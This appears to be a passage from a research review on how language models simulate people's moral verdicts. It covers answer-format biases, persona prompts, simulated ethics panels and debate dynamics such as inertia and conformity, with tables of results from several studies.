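More reasoning effort did not reduce every bias. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6's pull towards the last option shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its pull towards a word stayed about the same. Luna's figure on the usual test hardly changed, at −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09 for no, low and high effort, while its pull towards the affirmative verdict dropped from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. GPT-5.4-mini's figure rose from +0.01 to +0.19, then fell to +0.11. The effect of reasoning therefore has to be measured for each model and question format.

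### Answers in the model's own words

An experiment can also leave out the answer words. Huang showed models the story and both courses of action, and asked them to state in their own words what they would do. A second model then read each reply and recorded which course the first model had chosen, or that it had made no clear choice. Two judging models from different developers both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They sometimes disagreed about whether a reply contained a clear choice, but never about which course had been chosen.

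For each configuration, Huang compared these choices with the stance from the graded scale, dilemma by dilemma. The median correlation was 0.87, and the choices correlated equally well with $z$ from the yes-or-no questions. A given model therefore ranks the dilemmas in nearly the same order under all three ways of asking. But a correlation is unaffected by a shift that is equal across all the dilemmas, so free text could still make a model somewhat more or less willing to break rules overall.

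Converting written answers into verdicts worked far better in Huang's experiment than with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's free-form advice, probably because Huang's models had to choose between two stated courses of action. In both experiments, judging models were unreliable at recognising replies that took no side, as Elkins and Chun also found. In Huang's check of 120 difficult cases, the human and the judging models almost always agreed on which course a reply chose. On whether the reply chose a course at all, the human agreed with one judging model in only 88% of cases and with the other in only 78%.

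Asking for free-text answers also doesn't remove differences between simulators. On one dilemma about Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99 on the graded scale, in favour of the sacrifice, while the other models averaged about −0.67 and people were at −0.19. Gemini's written answers also favoured the sacrifice, so the answer format didn't cause the difference.

### Which answers are on offer, and what the model should look for

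The dilemmas so far have offered two answers. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. A *compromise* keeps an important aim from each side, and a *reframed* option changes the conflict itself, for instance by bringing in someone neither side had considered. In the cat dilemma, a compromise might be to find a foster home until the ex-partner returns. Five people judged each dilemma, and their most common choice was one of the added options in 61% of cases. A panel that can only vote for or against the narrator might therefore record a verdict that most of its members would abandon if they had a third choice.

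The prompt told the models to consider whether each option was ethical, was feasible and helped to resolve the conflict. The last criterion favours a compromise, so Choi and colleagues tried other versions of the prompt on 12 models, shuffling the order of the options each time. The table shows the results averaged over the models.

| What the prompt asks the model to consider | Chose a compromise or reframed option |
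|---|---|
| No stated criteria | 49% |
| Ethics | 52% |
| Ethics and feasibility | 57% |
| Ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict | 58% |
| Resolving the conflict | 60% |

All 12 models chose the added options more often when the prompt stressed resolving the conflict than when it stated no criteria. The increase ranged from 4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 16 for Claude Opus 4.5. Other criteria had opposite effects on some models. Asking the models to consider only ethics lowered GPT-4o's rate from 46% to 41% but raised Opus 4.5's from 53% to 60%.

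Because the criteria change the question, these shifts don't show that the models are unreliable. But a designer who tells six simulated people to seek common ground has partly determined the result. The human participants chose the option they found most appropriate, and nobody tested how much the criteria would change their choices, so we don't know how much more, if at all, the models shift than people would.

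Who wrote the options affected the models' choices much more. People had written the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 had written them for the other 143. The human participants chose the added options about equally often in both groups (60% and 62%). The 15 models that took the full test chose them 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had.

Choi and colleagues warn that the two sets of options belong to different dilemmas, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of authorship. Still, if GPT-5 had received dilemmas that suit a compromise, the human rate should have risen too. Models from every developer in the study shared the preference, so it isn't just GPT-5 favouring its own text. The gap was 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25 to 52 points for the others. Designers often have a model draft the options for a ballot, and on this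 evidence an option polished by a model may win votes from simulated people that it would not win from real ones.

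## Model experiments that change the persona

In most of the experiments so far, the model judged a dilemma without being given a persona. Changing the persona may rightly change the verdict, so it is useful to compare the size of that change with how much real people's verdicts differ, and with how much the verdict changes when the same person is described differently. Researchers have often replaced one persona with another, but have rarely described the same person in two ways.

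### Variation within and between personas

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models play 100 personas and answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a moral psychology survey with 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half the items ask how relevant a consideration is to deciding what is right, and half ask how far the respondent agrees with a moral statement. All answers are whole numbers from 0 to 5. Each model answered every item ten times per persona at a temperature of 0.1, giving the number before the reasons. Each request contained only one item, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

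The researchers then computed two measures for each model:

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{q=1}^{30}\tau_q$$

Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the ten ratings that one persona gives to one item, averaged over all personas and items. Its inverse, $R$, is *moral robustness*, which is high when each persona rates an item consistently. The term $\tau_q$ is the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings on item $q$. Its mean over the items, $S$, is *moral susceptibility*, which is high when different personas give different ratings.

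If the simulated nurse rates an item 4 nine times and 5 once, the standard deviation is 0.32. If every persona varied this much on every item, $R$ would be 3.2, which is close to the value for the least robust models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings vary much less, about as much as if one in 340 were a point off.

| Model | Robustness $R$ | Average spread within a persona, in rating points | Susceptibility $S$ |
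|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Across all 15 models, robustness ranges from about 3.3 to 108, but susceptibility only from 0.66 to 1.04. The correlation between them is close to zero (−0.03), so a model's consistency on reruns does not predict how much a persona will change its answers.

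Costa and colleagues call $R$ "robustness", but they used one prompt template throughout, so it reflects sampling noise and not the effect of wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest $R$, yet without reasoning it had the strongest pull towards "no" on Huang's usual yes-or-no test. $R$ also depends on the temperature, which the designer chooses. In the OpenAI models, $R$ fell quickly as the temperature rose, while $S$ changed much less.

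No real people matching the 100 descriptions answered the questionnaire, so it is hard to say whether a given $S$ is too high or too low. Some personas moved the models' average ratings a long way. Without a persona, the averages were 2.55 for authority and 1.95 for purity. One persona raised them to 4.58 and 4.40, and another lowered them to 1.64 and 1.02. If a model kept refusing to rate an item while playing a persona, the researchers dropped that persona for that model. Models that refuse to play extreme characters may therefore look less susceptible than they are.

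Model family accounts for 96% of the variance in $\log R$, with the Claude models far ahead, while model size makes no clear difference. Costa and colleagues therefore infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the phase that refines the assistant character. Susceptibility varies little and shows no clear family pattern, so they attribute it to pre-training, the earlier text-prediction phase.

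Neither claim comes from an experiment on training. Models in one family probably share much of their pre-training as well as their post-training, so differences between families don't show which one is responsible. The claim about susceptibility is the weaker of the two because the sample is too small to tell whether families differ. Family accounts for 54% of the variance in susceptibility, but sorting the 15 models into six groups at random would account for 36% on average. The researchers also conjecture that training Claude to criticise its own answers against written principles helps it represent how other people reason about morality.

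### Five hundred personas with the same lean

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* tested personas on 131 posts from r/AmItheAsshole for which human annotators were evenly split between blaming the narrator and blaming the others. GPT-4o shortened each post to about 200 words. Each of the 500 personas combined an age, a gender, one of six countries, a social class, one of four political positions and a personality profile. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B wrote about 250 words of reasoning in character, then rated the dispute from 1 (the narrator is more to blame) to 5 (the others are). Because the annotators were evenly split, the human average is 3.

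Political position and personality changed the ratings most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas most. Open and agreeable personas assigned less blame, and conscientious ones assigned more. Gender and country had detectable effects in GPT-4o but not in Claude or Llama.

The prompts help explain this ranking. They instructed the model to reflect every aspect of its identity in its judgment, which invites exaggeration. The personality profiles also contained moral content. The disagreeable profile described a person of "distrust, immorality, selfishness", and the agreeable one described "a moral compass". These descriptions come close to telling the model how to judge, whereas a country's name can affect the verdict only through the model's associations with that country.

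Personas changed how much the models blamed the narrator, but usually not which side they blamed more. GPT-4o, Claude and Llama averaged below 3, meaning they blamed the narrator more, in every persona group and also without a persona (2.86, 2.63 and 2.61). According to the paper's main text, Qwen3 averaged 3.15 without a persona and more often blamed the others, but a figure caption says that its persona groups also fell below 3.

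In the variance model, this lean belongs to $\mu$, the constant that no test of variation can detect. Even if a designer filled a panel with Nigerians, Brazilians, socialists and conservatives, every member would still have it. The best evidence that the lean comes from the simulator is that Llama and Qwen3 received the same posts and instructions, yet their averages differ by 0.54 points and lie on opposite sides of neutral.

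The comparison with the human average of 3 is less secure, since the annotators judged the original posts and the models judged GPT-4o's shortened versions. The annotators also didn't resemble the 500 personas, so some of the groups described might blame narrators more than Reddit users do. The order of the answers also affects the lean. Reversing the two positions raised Llama's average over its personas from 2.71 to 3.05 and lowered GPT-4o's from 2.72 to 2.59. Averaging the two orders gives 2.88 for Llama and 2.66 for GPT-4o, so Llama's lean shrinks by more than half and GPT-4o's grows slightly.

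Having a persona at all also affected the verdicts. GPT-4o blamed the narrator more in every persona group than it did without a persona, whereas Llama blamed the narrator less on average when given one.

Asking a different question may reverse the lean toward blaming the narrator. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked models whether the main actor's behaviour was acceptable, using rewritten posts from the same forum. On posts that divided human commenters about evenly, the models often settled on a single answer, usually "acceptable", which clears the narrator. Both studies included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the posts and the rewriting differed, so the comparison isn't controlled. The two results could also be compatible, since someone can find the narrator's conduct acceptable and still think the narrator slightly more to blame. Still, a designer who has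 seen a simulator blame narrators in one format can't assume it will do so in another.

### Debates between the personas

In the same study, the researchers then had personas debate each post in ten pairs, each made up of two personas who had started on different sides. The two took turns for up to five rounds, and the speaker rated the post again after each turn. The prompt told the personas that they could keep or change their rating and that honesty mattered more than consistency. The debate ended early if the ratings converged.

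Libertarian personas reached agreement more often and faster than authoritarian ones. Personas high in openness, agreeableness or conscientiousness also agreed more often. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* interprets some of these results as persuasive success, but a persona that gives in easily also reaches agreement often, so the agreement rate can't show who persuaded whom. The paper also reports the share of agreements that matched a persona's own starting view. This share was higher for personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion, which suggests that the open and agreeable personas often reached agreement by yielding.

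The paper points out that these patterns resemble findings about human personality. The resemblance is weak evidence that the simulations are accurate, because nobody ran the same debates with people. A model trained on text about agreeable people can also reproduce the known pattern without predicting how any actual person would behave.

The probability the models gave their chosen rating rose from roughly 76% at the start of the debates to 99% at the end, whether or not the persona had changed its mind. By the final ballot, the model has already argued at length for a position, and that text largely determines its rating. Rerunning only the final ballot would therefore give a noise floor close to zero, but rerunning the whole debate could still produce a different result.

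Reversing which persona spoke first made no detectable difference to agreement or confidence in GPT-4o or Llama.

### Simulated groups and real groups

A persona should shift a model's verdicts about as much as real membership of the group shifts people's. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) could check this in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and hundreds of thousands of them had given both their answers and their demographic details. Kim and colleagues gave 10,000 such scenarios to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 under 14 personas in seven opposing pairs, such as a man and a woman or a conservative and a progressive.

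For each persona, the researchers computed nine preferences. Each one is the difference between how often the answers spare one kind of character and how often they spare another, such as the young and the old. The distance between two opposing personas is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left(v_i^{(1)} - v_i^{(2)}\right)^2}$$

where $v_i^{(1)}$ and $v_i^{(2)}$ are the two personas' values for preference $i$.

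Among real participants, the distance was greatest between age groups and between men and women, while conservatives and progressives answered much alike. The models' distances were larger overall, and the political label changed their answers the most. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, equivalent to a difference of 16 percentage points on each of the nine preferences. Social status contributed a good deal to this gap, since the conservative persona favoured saving people of higher status and the progressive persona favoured those of lower status. No human group reversed any of the nine preferences.

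GPT-4o is therefore overly sensitive to the description of the person, as the simulated survey respondents of Suchecki and Florès were. One explanation is that the prompt "You are a conservative person" doesn't specify how conservative the person is. Participants placed themselves on a scale from conservative to progressive, and many chose the middle, so the real groups may include plenty of people who lean only slightly either way. A designer who writes that sentence for a panel member probably gets an archetypal conservative, even if the panel is meant to represent ordinary voters.

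Personas didn't reliably bring GPT-4o closer to people either. Without a persona, its preferences were at a distance of 0.85 from those of all participants together. Only 6 of the 14 personas were closer than that to the group they represented, and the progressive persona was the furthest away, at 1.16. With GPT-3.5, 13 of 14 personas were closer than the model was without one. Llama 2's results are almost unusable for some groups, because it gave a clear answer in only 6% of cases as a very religious person and 7% as a conservative. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact distances may not carry over to newer models.

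Russo and colleagues tested whether personas reproduce the split of opinion among people, which matters more for a panel. For each of 1,618 Reddit dilemmas, they compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of model answers that did, using as many answers as there were comments. The best single model, OpenAI's o1, was off by 23 percentage points on average without a persona. Personas with an age and gender drawn from the forum's users were off by 29 points, and personas with an age, gender and political leaning inferred from each commenter's history were off by 27. A mix of models without personas was off by 22. In this test, varying the model reproduced human disagreement at least as well as varying the demographic descriptions.

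### Telling the simulator what to value

Descriptions can also state a person's moral outlook directly. Russo and colleagues listed the values that commenters appealed to in their explanations, such as honesty, inclusivity or child welfare, and measured how often each came up for each topic. They drew a few weighted values at random for each simulated commenter. This cut the average error from 22 points to 8, and from 31 points to 5 on the most disputed dilemmas.

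The improvement is large, but Russo and colleagues took the values from the explanations of the same commenters whose verdicts they were trying to match. The method therefore shows that a simulator can reproduce a split of opinion when it is given a rough version of people's reasons. For a new question, such as how to share ventilators, someone would have to collect or guess those reasons.

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (January 2026) changed only the moral outlook in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*. They told 12 models to endorse or reject one of seven moral values. Five were the concerns in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The others were utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total benefit, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. The models then answered the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which scores economic views from left to right and social views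 from libertarian to authoritarian, each from −10 to +10. Because the test measures political positions rather than moral verdicts, the study is indirect evidence about panels.

For most values, the shifts were large. Models were on average 6.8 points more authoritarian when they endorsed authority than when they rejected it. Endorsing care moved them 5.8 points to the left, and endorsing utilitarianism moved them 2.4 points to the right. Deontology had a weaker and less consistent effect. When GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well the models' stated reasons reflected their assigned value, deontology scored between 1.7 and 2.1, while care scored above 4. A list of questionnaire answers apparently doesn't convey deontology well enough for a model to reason from it.

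The same outlook also shifted some models' answers more than others'. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest stayed closest to its usual answers and the 32-billion-parameter version changed its stance most often.

Deontological instructions had more effect than consequentialist ones in Philosophy Bench, a 2026 test by Benedict Brady that gives models 100 ethically problematic requests, such as one from a sales executive who wants confidential customer data before a deadline. Three models score each response by majority vote. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, instructions to think in terms of duties made models much more sceptical of arguments from good consequences, while instructions to think in terms of consequences had a weaker effect on their adherence to rules. Of the models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted most when the system message asked for either outlook,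 and it refused more requests after any moral instruction. The article does not report the size of these shifts.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a rule against lying bears directly on whether to hand over customer data but has little to do with taxes or immigration. The asymmetry in Philosophy Bench could still distort a panel like Zohny's, where a consequentialist debates people with other outlooks. If the simulator plays the rule-follower wholeheartedly and the consequentialist with reservations, the rule-follower's position will be argued better. Philosophy Bench instructed the models themselves, not characters they were playing, and nobody seems to have tested this with personas.

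### Describing the same person in other words

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types of persona prompt, which combine three ways of assigning the role with three ways of describing the person. The prompt can address the model directly ("You are a..."), ask it to think of someone, or use an interview format. It can describe "a Hispanic woman", list her attributes one by one, or call her "Ms. Garcia". Unlike the other two descriptions, the name leaves the model to guess her background, and it may also suggest an age or a social class.

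Costa and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and *Synthetic Socratic Debates* each used a single template. When two of their personas disagree, part of the difference may come from the template affecting each persona differently, which is the $c_{ps}$ term in the variance model. Jang and colleagues removed details from their descriptions of South Korean citizens, which changed the information as well as the wording.

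The study by Yuan and colleagues comes closest to describing one person in different ways, because it conveys the same moral value in several formats. Two formats gave the model the same completed moral questionnaire. One presented the answers as the model's own, and the other presented them as a person's and asked the model to predict that person's politics. A third replaced the questionnaire with one line saying that the model strongly endorsed or rejected the value. The table shows how far endorsing each value, compared with rejecting it, moved the models on the social axis. Positive numbers are moves towards the authoritarian end.

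| Moral value | Questionnaire, "your" answers | Questionnaire, "a person's" answers | One-line label | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −3.67 | −4.94 | −5.47 | not measured |
| Fairness | −3.89 | −4.82 | −4.26 | not measured |
| Loyalty | +5.36 | +6.64 | +8.61 | not measured |
| Authority | +6.80 | +7.53 | +9.12 | not measured |
| Purity | +4.83 | +5.31 | +7.17 | not measured |
| Utilitarianism | +1.95 | +2.82 | +1.03 | +1.86 |
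| Deontology | −0.68 | −1.46 | +0.89 | −1.52 |

The first two columns are the cleanest comparison because the questionnaire answers are identical. Attributing those answers to someone else made the shift on the social axis larger for all seven values. The increase was between 10% and 45% for every value except deontology, where the shift more than doubled from a small base. Shifts on the economic axis changed by less than 0.6 points. A designer who writes "you are a parish priest" and one who writes "predict what this parish priest would say" might therefore get priests who differ in severity. Yuan and colleagues also asked models to act as a political strategist and pick the answer that would appeal to the person. This produced even larger shifts for most values, but it is a different question, so models aren't wrong to answer it differently.

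The label's "strongly endorses" is more emphatic than agreement with a few questionnaire items, which may explain why the label produced larger shifts for loyalty, authority and purity. But emphasis can't explain why the label weakened the effect of utilitarianism and reversed that of deontology.

The last column comes from 100 real participants. The researchers used their answers to moral dilemmas to form groups of 30 that mostly endorsed or mostly rejected each theory. Counting both axes, the label comes closest to the human shift for utilitarianism but is furthest from it for deontology, where the "a person's" format is closest. These rankings are tentative because the groups are small and real people only lean towards a theory, whereas the prompts had the models endorse it outright.

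The study collected no human data for the five values where the formats shifted the models most. Without that baseline, a designer can't tell which version of the authority-minded person is realistic, but the choice still affects the panel. If the priest's file states in one line that he strongly endorses authority, and the law student's file lists survey answers that express the same view, the simulator will probably make the priest more authoritarian than the student.

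## Experiments on debates between simulated people

By the time the six people on the cat panel vote, most of the text in the prompt is discussion. The interaction protocol is the designer's set of rules for who speaks when, what each speaker can read and what the speakers should try to achieve. Real committees need such rules too, so a verdict that depends on them may still be faithful. It is less faithful when simulated people react to the rules differently from real people, or change sides for reasons unrelated to anything the others said.

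### Speaking at the same time or in turn

Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested the effect of speaking order in a 2025 study, revised in 2026. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 disputed Reddit dilemmas, two models at a time. The prompt called the debaters Agent 1 and Agent 2, and the models debated as themselves rather than as simulated people.

In a simultaneous debate, each model gives a verdict and an explanation before reading the other's. If the verdicts differ, each model reads the other's answer and both judge again, for up to four rounds. In a sequential debate, the second model reads the first model's answer before giving its own, even in the first round. The table covers the simultaneous debates, and every figure is a share of the 1,000 dilemmas.

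| Pair | Agreed in the first round | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict. It did so in only six debates against Gemini, although the two models reached agreement on 290 dilemmas where they had first disagreed, so only Gemini moved in at least 284 of those. GPT-4.1 also blamed the other party far more often at the start, in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with 51% to 56% for the other two models. The final verdicts in its debates mostly leaned the same way. Most of these late agreements repeated GPT-4.1's first answer, even though a transcript would show two debaters working their way to agreement.

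GPT-4.1 became compliant when the models took turns. Nearly 90% of the debates ended in agreement after one round when Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, but only 40% did when GPT-4.1 answered first. The two models agreed on 66% of the dilemmas without reading each other's verdicts, so GPT-4.1 agreed more often after reading Claude's verdict, while Claude agreed less often after reading GPT-4.1's. It is unclear why Claude agreed less often. Gemini, like GPT-4.1, usually adopted the first speaker's verdict.

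When all three models took turns, they reached agreement in nearly every debate, but the verdict depended on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude third, they found the other party at fault in over 70% of the dilemmas. This tendency disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Speaking order had no such effect in the persona debates of *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, perhaps because each persona had rated the dispute before the debate began.

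### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen explain these patterns with two tendencies. *Inertia* is the tendency to repeat one's own last verdict, and *conformity* is the tendency to give a verdict that others have already given. To estimate both, they fitted a statistical model in which each possible verdict $v$ has a score:

$$\text{score}(v) = L_v + D_v + I x_v + P y_v + W z_v$$

$L_v$ is the debater's general liking for the verdict, and $D_v$ is how strongly the dilemma invites it. $I$ is the debater's inertia, which is added only if the debater gave this verdict in the previous round ($x_v$ is 1 if so and 0 otherwise). $P$ and $W$ measure conformity. The score rises by $P$ for each time the verdict came up in earlier rounds ($y_v$) and by $W$ for each speaker who has already given it in the current round ($z_v$). Each model has its own values of $I$, $P$ and $W$. A softmax with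 a temperature of 1 turns the scores into probabilities.

The table gives the estimates as multipliers on the odds of a verdict, so 2 doubles the odds and 1 leaves them unchanged.

| Model | It gave the verdict in the last round | The verdict came up in an earlier round | Another speaker just gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

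If a debater is undecided about whether to clear or blame the narrator who gave up the cat, and the only previous speaker blamed the narrator, the probability that the debater also blames the narrator would be 90% for GPT-4.1, 84% for Gemini and 51% for Claude.

GPT-4.1 has both the highest inertia and the highest conformity within a round, which explains why it tends to keep its verdict in simultaneous debates but agree with the other speaker in sequential ones. In a simultaneous debate, it gives a verdict before seeing the other speaker's, then repeats it. In a sequential debate, the second speaker has no verdict of its own to repeat in the first round, so only conformity applies.

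The inertia figures may be too high, because the statistical model has terms for each debater and each dilemma but none for a debater's own view of a particular dilemma. A language model that judges a case the same way every time, with or without a debate, will therefore seem to have high inertia. GPT-4.1 gave the most repeatable verdicts of the models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva reran on single dilemmas, so part of its inertia is probably just consistency. A version of the statistical model that lets inertia and conformity reinforce each other fits the data better and gives lower inertia for all three language models, although their ranking stays the same.

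These tendencies also differ between simulators. DeepSeek V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1, but it was about half as likely to give a verdict if another model had just given it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, changed its verdict in 45% of dilemmas but still failed to agree in 28% to 31% of its debates, because its changes often did not bring the debaters closer to agreement.

### What the debaters are told

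The default prompt instructed the models to put reaching the correct verdict first and not to switch merely to agree. Deleting these instructions did not change how often the models revised their verdicts, but rewriting them did. One alternative made agreement as important as correctness, and another instructed each model to focus on convincing its opponent. The table shows the share of dilemmas that ended without agreement in simultaneous debates.

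| Pair | Correct verdict first | Agreement equally important | Convince the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

All three models changed their verdicts more often when agreement counted equally. GPT-4.1's rate rose most but remained the lowest. The paper reports that agreement did not become more common, but its table shows fewer failures to agree for two of the three pairs, and less than half as many for the pair of GPT-4.1 and Gemini. The instruction to convince the opponent made revisions rarer and stalemates more common. These are sensible responses to different instructions, and a human jury would probably respond to them too. Nobody gave the instructions to people, so it is unknown whether the models responded more strongly than people would, or by how much.

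Gemini's verdicts changed when the prompt set up a debate. When it judged the 1,000 dilemmas alone, it blamed only the other party in 26% to 27% of cases. In the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it had read anything from its opponent, it did so in 51% to 52%. GPT-4.1 and Claude changed much less. The mention of a debate may not be the only cause, since the solo prompt also calls the model a tool, while the debate prompt gives it a name and a reply format. A designer who compares Gemini's solo verdicts with its verdicts after a debate would attribute to the discussion a shift that happened before it started.

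The number assigned to a debater may also affect its verdicts. GPT-4.1 blamed only the other party in the dilemma in 78.8% of its first verdicts when debating Claude and 84.9% when debating Gemini, although nothing in the prompt revealed the opponent's identity. The agent number is the only part of the printed prompt that could differ between the two sets of debates. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran every debate once, which is enough for averages over 1,000 dilemmas but gives little indication of how any single dilemma would come out on a second run.

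### Two new members on an ethics panel

Changing the members of a panel ought to affect its verdict more than changing the seating. Zohny ran his ventilator debate twice and replaced two of the six members for the second run. The four rules on the ballot were:

- reassessment: patients with the best prognosis get ventilators, with a review every 48 hours that can move a ventilator to someone else;
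- lottery: prognosis decides, and a weighted lottery breaks ties;
- one-time allocation: nobody loses a ventilator for another patient's sake;
- extra points for essential workers, which nobody voted for.

| Member | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | lottery | lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | reassessment | lottery |
| Consequentialist | reassessment | lottery |
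| Virtue ethicist | lottery | one-time allocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | lottery | not on the panel |
| Care ethicist | lottery | not on the panel |
| Kantian deontologist | not on the panel | one-time allocation |
| Legal adviser | not on the panel | lottery |

Both panels chose the lottery by four votes to two. Of the four members who sat on both, three changed their vote (the paper's abstract says that all four changed their position). The panels also gave different reasons. The first discussed the bond between patients and staff and whether taking a ventilator away is a form of killing, while the second discussed the right to life in European human rights law and duties that hold whatever the consequences.

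The outcome would have been the same if nobody had changed sides. If the four continuing members had kept their old votes, they and the two newcomers would have given the lottery three votes, reassessment two and one-time allocation one. But on the most painful question, whether to take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another, the panel was opposed by four votes to two the first time and unanimously the second. A designer who had put only that question on the ballot would have reported that the panel had moved from division to agreement.

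Zohny attributes the nurse's change of position to the legal adviser, who argued that no English authority supports withdrawal for reallocation. This is plausible, since the nurse's persona had a new argument to consider. But he ran each panel only once, so he can't rule out that the nurse would also have changed position in a rerun of the first panel.

Another reason for doubt is that the simulator can produce a calculation to support whichever option the discussion favours. On the first panel, the consequentialist persona calculated that the benefit of moving ventilators was about six times the harm to staff. On the second, it assigned values to lawsuits, lost trust and resignations, and found that these outweighed the lives saved. In his post for the Uehiro Oxford Institute, Zohny lists invented studies and unreliable figures among the system's limitations.

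### Drift towards the model's own stance

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a simulated Republican and a simulated Democrat discuss gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third speaker was described only as "You are an American", so its views served as a stand-in for the model's own. After each round of speeches, all three privately rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The main results are averages over 40 GPT-3.5 debates per topic, each with different personas.

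The third speaker's ratings stayed steady, while the partisans' ratings moved towards them. The third speaker leaned towards the Democrat on three of the four topics, and on those topics the Republican's ratings moved the most. The partisans' ratings moved in the same direction when the third speaker was absent. Even two simulated Republicans became more moderate when they talked to each other. By contrast, in an experiment with real Labour and Conservative supporters in England, talking to like-minded people made the groups more polarised.

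Taubenfeld and colleagues then kept the personas the same and changed only the model simulating them. They had a small open model, Mistral 7B, answer 100 political questions as a Republican, 20 times each, and trained it further on those 2,000 answers. In the new debates all three speakers, including the Democrat, moved towards Republican views. This is strong evidence that the model determines where a debate ends up, which is part of $\mu$ in the variance model.

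The three models in the study are now well out of date. The experiment also left open how much the partisans influenced each other during the conversation, since they might have moved just as far while talking to themselves.

### Taking details away from a persona

Jang and colleagues filled that gap in 2026 with models as recent as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6-sol, their main simulator. To check the personas' opinions before any debate, they asked 640 simulated South Koreans eight policy questions from two national surveys. The sample had equal numbers of personas for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each question offered two positions. For example, one question asked whether climate funding should go first to adaptation, such as infrastructure for floods and heat waves, or to the switch to renewable energy.

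They then tested progressively shorter personas. The full version had a demographic profile and a life story. The second had one line with sex, age group, education and region. The third had only the sentence "You are a South Korean citizen", and the last condition had no persona. The table shows the percentage choosing the first position on each question.

| First position, and its alternative | Full persona | Demographics only | "South Korean citizen" | No persona | Real survey |
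|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment first, not growth | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Stronger penalties, not voluntary efforts | 43 | 38 | 16 | 18 | 54 |
| Climate adaptation, not energy transition | 97 | 89 | 19 | 1 | 70 |
| Renewable-energy technology, not recycling technology | 12 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| Flexible work, not higher parental-leave pay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| More childcare services, not a better curriculum | 79 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 58 |
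| Tax benefits, not cash support | 11 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Easier home loans, not special housing allocations | 98 | 97 | 50 | 49 | 53 |
| Average distance from the survey, in points | 31 | 30 | 39 | 41 | |

Support for climate adaptation fell from 97% to 89%, then to 19% and finally to 1%. The largest drop, 70 points, came when the four demographic facts were removed. Those facts can't justify so large a change, because support for adaptation in the real survey ranged only from 50% to 74% across groups defined by sex, age, education or region. Among the full personas it ranged from 94% to 100%. The description moved the model from near-unanimity for renewables to near-unanimity for adaptation, rather than making its answers vary as those of real Koreans do.

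Adding the life story to the demographic facts mattered more on climate technology, where it cut support for renewable-energy technology from 76% to 12%. But averaged over the eight questions, the longer description did not bring the answers closer to the survey results.

The four versions also ran at different temperatures (0, 0.7, 1 and 1). The difference in temperature probably explains little, because the average distance from the survey was still 31 points when Jang and colleagues ran the full personas at a temperature of 1.

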